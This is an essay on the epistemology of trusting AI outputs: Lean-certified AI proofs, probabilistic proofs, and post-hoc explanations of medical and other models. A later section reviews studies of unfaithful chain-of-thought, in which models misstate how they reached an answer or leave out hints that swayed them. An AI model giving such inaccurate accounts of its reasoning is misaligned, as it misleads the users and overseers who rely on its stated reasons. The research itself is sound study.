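In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey argue that if a language model merely announces a theorem, its track record can provide only inductive evidence for it, because nobody can follow how the model reached the result. A proof checker, by contrast, automates the checking that people do. Someone who understands the checker could in principle say what it is doing at any moment, for example that it is checking inference 15,435, a case of modus ponens. Duede and Davey conclude that people can know a priori from the checker that a correct proof exists, even if the proof is too long to read and nobody understands how the model found it.

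If they are right, the kernel's verdict is a privileged ground, and Maya doesn't need her second premise. But Appel and Haken wrote their program, while Maya may not know what rules the kernel applies. If it is enough that experts understand the kernel, her justification seems to depend on trusting them. If she has to understand it herself, many Lean users don't qualify, although they could learn. She also still needs her third premise, because the kernel hasn't checked it. She can check it by reading the definitions, which is ordinary mathematical thinking, so it needn't make her knowledge empirical.

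### Nearly certain proofs

Burge and Tymoczko disagree about the kind of justification a computer provides. Fallis (2002) asks in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* why mathematicians care about the kind of justification at all, if a method is reliable enough. His main example is Michael Rabin's test for whether a number *n* is prime. If *n* isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers are *witnesses*, which have an easily checked property that no number has when *n* is prime. The test picks *k* smaller numbers at random. If *n* isn't prime, the probability that none of them is a witness is at most (1/4)*ᵏ*.

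Mathematicians use this test in cryptography but don't accept it as a proof. They do accept trial division, which means dividing *n* by every number from 2 up to its square root. Fallis argues that Rabin's test can be more reliable, partly because it needs far fewer calculations. Suppose that *n* is the product of two large primes, and that a computer gets one division in a trillion wrong. Trial division can show that *n* isn't prime only when the computer divides by the smaller prime, so it will give the wrong answer one time in a trillion. With 30 random numbers, Rabin's test will miss every witness less than once in a million trillion times.

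Fallis therefore thinks that caution can't explain why mathematicians reject such tests, and that they may have no good epistemic reason to do so. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, he is inclined to think that results established this way belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. If he is right, Maya's certificate can establish a theorem just as well as a proof she has read can.

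Fallis adds, in a message quoted in Goodman's *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2003), that evidence for a finite claim of this sort is also evidence that the claim has a deductive proof. If *n* is prime, for example, trial division would prove it. So if Duede and Davey are right that a checker can show that a proof exists, other kinds of evidence can show this too.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, defends the mathematicians. A proof is *transferable* if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. Suppose an author publishes 30 numbers, none of which is a witness. Readers can check each number, but they also have to trust that the author picked them at random. Even if *n* isn't prime, up to a quarter of the numbers below *n* might not be witnesses, so a dishonest author could list 30 of those. Trial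 division doesn't require this trust. Easwaran regards transferability as a virtue for a community, and thinks a solitary mathematician wouldn't need it.

A Lean proof is transferable in the sense that Maya can run the kernel on her own computer, without taking anyone's word for the result or knowing how the author found the proof. But she will be convinced without considering the steps, and the proof may be too long for her to do otherwise. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that one recent AI proof in Lean is 17.4 million lines long. At one line per second, without a break, she would need 201 days to read it. Easwaran wants his criterion to admit the computer-aided proofs that mathematicians already accept, so he can't require people to go through every step by hand. But if running the kernel counts as considering the steps,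 a proof can be transferable to someone who follows none of it.

Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that shared goals matter, but that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs, because a sceptical reader could repeat Rabin's test with her own random numbers. *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* offers a different reason for rejecting them. If someone could know from the test alone that a number is prime, she could also know from the odds alone that her lottery ticket will lose. Easwaran has an answer to this too, since the result of Rabin's test, like that of the eye program, depends on the particular case, while the odds of a lottery do not.

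### From the certificate to the understood proof

Scott Aaronson was in a position similar to Maya's in November 2026, when an AI system proved a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had made. They wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits by reading it exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer. After *T* readings, the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial varies enough, at least one bit has a substantial *influence* on it. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with

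*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in *f* when the bit flips. This is 0.25 for *x*₄, 0.02 for *x*₁ and *x*₂, and 0.01 for *x*₃. An ordinary computer can read an influential bit, find another in the polynomial that remains, and continue until the polynomial is almost constant. For most strings, it can then predict the quantum computer's answer after reading relatively few bits.

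The company PSI (Physical Superintelligence) obtained a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its system's run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition.

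Aaronson had reason to value the certificate. In 2019 he had announced a human proof of the same conjecture in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, where he later added that its authors had withdrawn it because of an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean's kernel would have rejected a false step of that kind.

The experts added justification mainly where the certificate is weakest, on whether the formal statement captures the conjecture. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想* that AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the formal proof and the draft of the paper, which a PSI researcher then reviewed. Suppose Aaronson had thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the conjecture was false and the formal statement had failed to capture it, and a one-in-a-million chance of a kernel error. If the experts would have noticed a false result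 nine times in ten, their approval should reduce the 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Even perfect checking of the individual steps would have removed only the one-in-a-million doubt.

Following the proof would also give Aaronson a different kind of reason, with premises about polynomials instead of Lean. If someone found a serious bug in the kernel, he would still have a good argument, whereas Maya would lose hers. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) draws a related distinction about Rabin's test. A run of the test can justify believing that a number is prime, but it doesn't meet mathematicians' own standard of justification.

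Neither of these gains is the same as understanding. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through a difficult manuscript as a graduate student until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He had a complete argument, but he understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

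With the Exponential Time Hypothesis, most of what mathematicians gained after the certificate seems to have been understanding. Fortnow hadn't verified OpenAI's proof when he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) described a simpler refutation. People already had good reason to believe the hypothesis was false, and these proofs gave them more, but they also made it possible to see why it was false.

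The mathematician William Thurston interpreted the four-colour controversy in the same way. In a passage that jasonhong quotes on an internet forum, he says the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected a desire for human understanding. Some theoretical computer scientists now want universities to test for understanding separately. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow 2026) quotes their proposal that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and examine more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

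An expert can also keep looking for another proof after one has a certificate. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she calls the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction "alien craziness". She still thought there might be a proof with a more natural construction.

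## Can an explanation given afterwards serve as the argument?

Lean accepts a theorem only when someone supplies a proof, but the program at Lena's eye clinic outputs "disease" without any argument. Developers can add software that produces an explanation after the output. Suppose Lena's screen also shows "leaking blood vessels". She now seems to have the premise about the patient's eye that she lacked. Whether she can use it as her argument depends partly on how the software produced those words, but more on what she can check.

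### Kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. For a photograph, the result is often a heat map. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of an applicant who learns that she would have got a loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. A *stand-in model* is a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs as the original, sometimes only for inputs similar to the one in question. Language models can also write reasons for their answers, but these are post-hoc only if the model writes them after the answer. Many models first write a *chain of thought*, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer but can be as inaccurate as reasons written afterwards.

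A small example shows how these kinds differ. Suppose the eye program uses only two features. *L* is 1 if the photograph shows leaking vessels and 0 if not, and *C* is 1 if it came from the hospital's camera and 0 if it came from an optician's. The program computes

score = 10 + 30*L* + 10*C* + 20*LC*

and flags anyone who scores at least 50. (A real program might have millions of terms, so reading the formula wouldn't help.) Lena's patient has leaking vessels and a hospital photograph, so she scores 70, which is 60 more than a patient with neither.

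SHAP, a popular attribution method, divides the 60 by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. If the vessels come first, they add 30 and the camera then adds 30. If the camera comes first, it adds 10 and the vessels then add 50. The vessels therefore get (30 + 50)/2 = 40 and the camera gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20.

The result has two simple counterfactual explanations. The patient would have scored 20 without the leaks, or 40 with an optician's photograph, and either score would have cleared her. A stand-in model might be the rule "flag anyone with leaking vessels". If nine in ten patients with leaks have hospital photographs, this rule gives the same result as the program for those patients and for everyone without leaks, but it leaves out the camera.

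Both counterfactuals are true, but a doctor who saw only the one about the vessels would be reassured, while a doctor who saw only the one about the camera would be alarmed. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that explanations of an output are almost never unique. Even the attribution depends on which patient is used for comparison. If that patient has no leaks, was photographed with the hospital's camera and scores 20, the attribution assigns all of the extra 50 points to the vessels and none to the camera.

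### Three questions about an explanation

An explanation can be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the output. It can also give the reader a reason to trust the system, or support the claim in the output. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of an unfaithful explanation. Researchers examined the internal computation of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when asked how it had got the answer, it gave the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. This explanation misreports how the model got the answer, but it is a sound argument that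 the sum is 95, and anyone who can add single digits can check it and adopt it.

Barez and colleagues also describe a medical version, in which a model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor could use the textbook reasons to verify the diagnosis. Her position is simpler than that of Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, who had a good proof but believed because of the cards. Only the model relied on copying, so the doctor can base her belief entirely on the textbook argument. Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations could make doctors trust the model too much and could hide systematic errors. That is a good reason not to trust the model with the next patient on the strength of its explanation, but it doesn't weaken the doctor's argument about this one.

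Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that leave out the computation. When people judge whether a judge's sentence was justified, they consider reasons such as the judge's belief that the offender was remorseful, not the activity of the judge's neurons. Zerilli thinks an explanation of a machine's decision is often good enough for judging whether the decision was justified if it has roughly the same form and helps people track how the machine behaves. Without the second condition, a developer could attach respectable reasons to any decision. That condition requires a kind of faithfulness to what the machine does across cases, but not to its inner workings.

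A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) discuss networks that learned to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers radiographers use to label left and right. Researchers tested this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers happened to predict the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, where the markers didn't predict it, the networks lost about half their performance.

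An explanation like this would help Lena when the specialist disagrees with the program. With the program's flag and the specialist's all-clear, she should have thought it about 33 per cent likely that the patient was ill. But suppose she learns that the program flagged the patient only because of a marker that has nothing to do with disease at her clinic. She should then ignore the flag, and the probability falls to

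(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03.

| Words on Lena's screen | What produced the flag | Faithful? | Reason to trust the program? | Support for the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaking vessels" | Leaking vessels | Yes | Some | Yes, if the vessels are leaking |
| "Leaking vessels" | A marker | No | None that is sound | Yes, if the vessels are leaking |
| "Marker in the corner" | A marker | Yes | No, a reason to doubt it | No |

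Lena can't tell from her screen whether the explanation "leaking vessels" is faithful. That matters a great deal if she is deciding how far to rely on the program, but not if she only wants to know about this patient and someone can check the vessels.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often want an explanation to tell them about more than one patient. They train a model to predict a disease and hope that explaining the model will show how the disease works. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation don't add up to a justified claim of this kind. They represent the situation as

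*f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*,

where *f* is the phenomenon, *h*\* is the trained model that approximates it, and *g*\* is the explanation that approximates the model. To test reliability, scientists compare the model's predictions with what happens. To test faithfulness, they compare the explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

More testing helps in cases like the X-ray markers. But suppose that sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position on the table, and a model detects the position instead of the disease. It will make the same predictions about every available patient as a model that detects the disease, so the two models will have identical test records. A sick patient lying as healthy patients do would reveal the difference. If no such patient turns up, scientists have to create the case, for example by altering an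 image, and to do that they must already know something about what the disease looks like.

Oh and Jin think the gap remains even if the model is right about everything. Suppose a wall has one brick in the top row, two in the next and so on down to 100 in the bottom row. One model predicts the number of bricks by adding up the rows, and another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both get 5,050, and both would be right about a wall of any height. A faithful explanation of the second model would report a multiplication and a halving, but building the wall involved no halving.

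They argue that a scientist would have the same evidence of reliability and faithfulness whether or not the model shared the phenomenon's structure, so this evidence can't justify her in believing that it does. As it stands, this argument would also rule out some justified beliefs. Ines would have the same evidence if her thermometer had jammed, and she is still justified. The argument works better in terms of probability. If models with the right structure and models with the wrong one are equally likely to pass both tests, passing them doesn't change the probability that a model has the right structure, just as Roxanne learned nothing about her fuel gauge from ten agreements. A scientist who thought that three in ten accurate models in her field share the structure of what they predict should still think so. To justify a higher figure, she needs other evidence, as Oh and Jin conclude.

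Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough to justify believing a prediction. A reliabilist might add that if accurate models in some field usually share the structure of the phenomenon, scientists who read the structure off them are using a reliable process and need no argument. This is coherent, but tests of predictions don't measure that sort of reliability. A scientist could also build known causes into the model, so that it can only work as the phenomenon does. They reply that she would then have supplied the structure herself, and that the model could still carry out each step in its own way.

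Oh had defended explanations of this kind two years earlier. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists learn from a model by moving back and forth between its behaviour, methods for explaining it, what they already know about the subject, and experiments. Oh calls the result *mediated understanding*. Oh's principle of *bounded factivity* allows an explanation to be only approximately true, provided its users acknowledge its limits. Physicists and biologists have long learned from models they know are simplified.

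Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Their most accurate model relied more on nerve tissue and two other types of cell than on beta cells, the insulin-producing cells that researchers have traditionally concentrated on. The explanations also led them to look at fat cells. They found that these were closer to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, in people with diabetes, even after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

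Oh could answer the later argument by pointing out that Klein and colleagues used the explanation to form a hypothesis and then measured the tissue, so they didn't infer anything about diabetes from reliability and faithfulness alone. Oh and Jin agree that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon *possibly* works, if other evidence makes the suggestion worth taking seriously. Their best reply is that the measurements justified the diabetes study's claim about fat cells. The measurements would support that claim just as well if the explanation had been unfaithful, and they leave open whether the fat cells contribute to the disease.

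The two papers' conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest. An explanation that helps researchers decide where to look is valuable because they could measure countless things in a slice of tissue. But one successful study doesn't show how often such suggestions are right, and Oh acknowledges relying on a single case. Oh also reports a proof that popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, although methods designed for a particular task can do much better.

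### Do language models' stated reasons match what moved them?

A language model's written reasons are easier to test than its inner workings. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), there were six kinds of hint, including an answer the user seems to favour and an answer in the question's metadata. If adding a hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned it in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

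Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged an influential hint at rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a newer DeepSeek model, so low rates aren't inevitable. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not find out about the hint.

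These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. An explanation can also omit a hint because it is incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by generating many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint was attributed to a professor, 16 attempts raised one small model's score for acknowledging it to nearly 0.9, although two other models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference for two other kinds of hint. But an ordinary user sees only one explanation, and if it leaves out what decided the answer, it gives her little help in judging the model.

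Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. In a faithful chain of thought, each step makes a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, and no important cause is missing. They say the reasoning should also be sound, but don't insist on it because a model can reason badly. It is better to leave soundness out, since users need an accurate report of bad reasoning to find the error. In one of their examples, a model calculates the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13. It miscalculates the longest side as 16, but later uses 13 without comment and correctly answers 30, whereas someone who followed the written steps would get 33.

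Other researchers ask whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and then slightly different versions of the same questions. Five other models predicted the new answers, with and without the original explanations. If *a* is their accuracy without the explanation and *b* their accuracy with it, the benefit is

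(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the benefit is 0.09/0.30, meaning it has removed 30 per cent of the errors. The actual benefits ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own responses largely from general ideas about causes. If the models were doing only that, the other models' explanations should have helped just as much.

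However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle might be a good argument for going straight on, but it didn't explain the choice.

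The same method can uncover reasons that a model doesn't state. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a mistake that the model Gemma-3-27B made about a short piece of code. A function with inputs called "max" and "min" returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had misled it. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict which changes to a prompt would matter. This may be because such tools detect ideas without showing what causes what. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also found that chains of thought don't always mention the concepts that drive an answer.

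Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests a stated reason by removing the defect it mentions. Several small models chose between films or people described in short profiles, then named something missing from a profile they had rejected, such as a director's date of death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact. In one of three versions of the experiment, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57), but the other two versions didn't confirm this. In one of those two, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in one it hadn't mentioned. So which profile the model criticised seems to matter, whatever the criticism was.

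Rastogi's most useful finding for users is that in about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. An argument with a false premise can't justify a belief for anyone who is able to see that the premise is false, and here a user only had to read the profile to see it.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Early experiments suggested that explanations don't help people notice an AI's mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that in a 2024 study, people who read ChatGPT's explanations judged less accurately when it was wrong. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations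 increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but showing people sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues wanted to study people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions, and showed them problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the chain of thought, a summary of it, a different model's explanation in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

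| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that other explanations mainly persuade. Their figures don't quite support this, because summaries also improved on the bare answer in both respects, though by less. When people saw no explanation, 47.3 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong, the highest proportion in any condition.

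The experiment was also small, with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, so the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about seven percentage points. The difference between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent could easily be due to chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers from 60.4 to 75 per cent is about twice the standard error, so it is better evidence.

Accepting more answers is reasonable if the system is usually right. Suppose people accepted answers at these rates from an AI that was right nine times in ten. They would judge 59 per cent of its answers correctly with no explanation and 72 per cent with the chain of thought. Almost all of this gain would come from accepting more answers. Even with the chain of thought, they would accept more than half of the wrong answers, and they would judge 90 per cent correctly if they accepted every answer.

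People's sense of understanding was a poor guide. In 83 per cent of cases, they said that the explanation in favour helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5 per cent for the chain of thought. But the explanation in favour came from a different model, which had played no part in producing the answer. This fits the experiments with switched photographs, where fluent explanations sounded just as convincing when they couldn't have been true.

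### When the user has an adequate argument

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways of discouraging people from relying too much on AI. One gets them to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and how reliable it is. An explanation can give its user an adequate argument in either way, but under different conditions.

To use "leaking vessels" as an argument about the patient, the user must be justified in believing that the vessels are leaking. A specialist can check the photograph. Lena can't recognise leaks, so she has to rely on the software's explanation, and she needs a track record for its explanations as well as for its outputs. She also can't infer that the vessels are leaking from the fact that the program flagged the patient, because that would be circular, like Aya inferring Sven's anger from the theft and then using his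 anger as evidence of the theft.

The leaks must then support the diagnosis, given everything else the user knows. An explanation that argues for one side is risky here. The model that wrote explanations in favour of DeepSeek-R1's answers did so for right and wrong answers alike, so the existence of an argument was no evidence that the answer was right. The king learned nothing from his jester's stories for the same reason. Only premises the user has grounds to accept can help her, and she must also consider what the explanation might have left out, such as another possible cause of the leaks. Seeing arguments for and against makes this easier, though she still has to assess them.

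The user must also rely on the argument. The specialist does so if she checks the photograph for leaks and would withdraw her diagnosis on finding none. If she would have accepted the program's output anyway, the explanation only makes her belief look supported. The program's track record might still justify her belief, but then that record is her argument.

None of this requires the explanation to be faithful, but the specialist needs a faithful one if she wants to know how much the program adds to her own judgement. Suppose she has already seen the leaks. If the program flagged the patient because of them, its output gives her little new evidence, and she would count the leaks twice if she treated it as independent. The output may give her a good deal of new evidence if the program responded to something she hadn't noticed.

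Faithfulness also matters to someone who wants to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote say that a decision is contestable when the person it affects has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. They doubt that a single counterfactual explanation will usually provide this, especially when the fault lies in the data. Suppose a bank's records show that an applicant has three debts when she has only one, and the bank tells her that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. The explanation is true and her recorded income is correct, so she finds nothing to object to. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. If she learned this way that the bank would have approved the loan with one debt, she could show it her accounts. She would then have an adequate argument that the bank should reconsider, with one premise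 about how its program decides and another about how many debts she has, which she knows better than the bank does.
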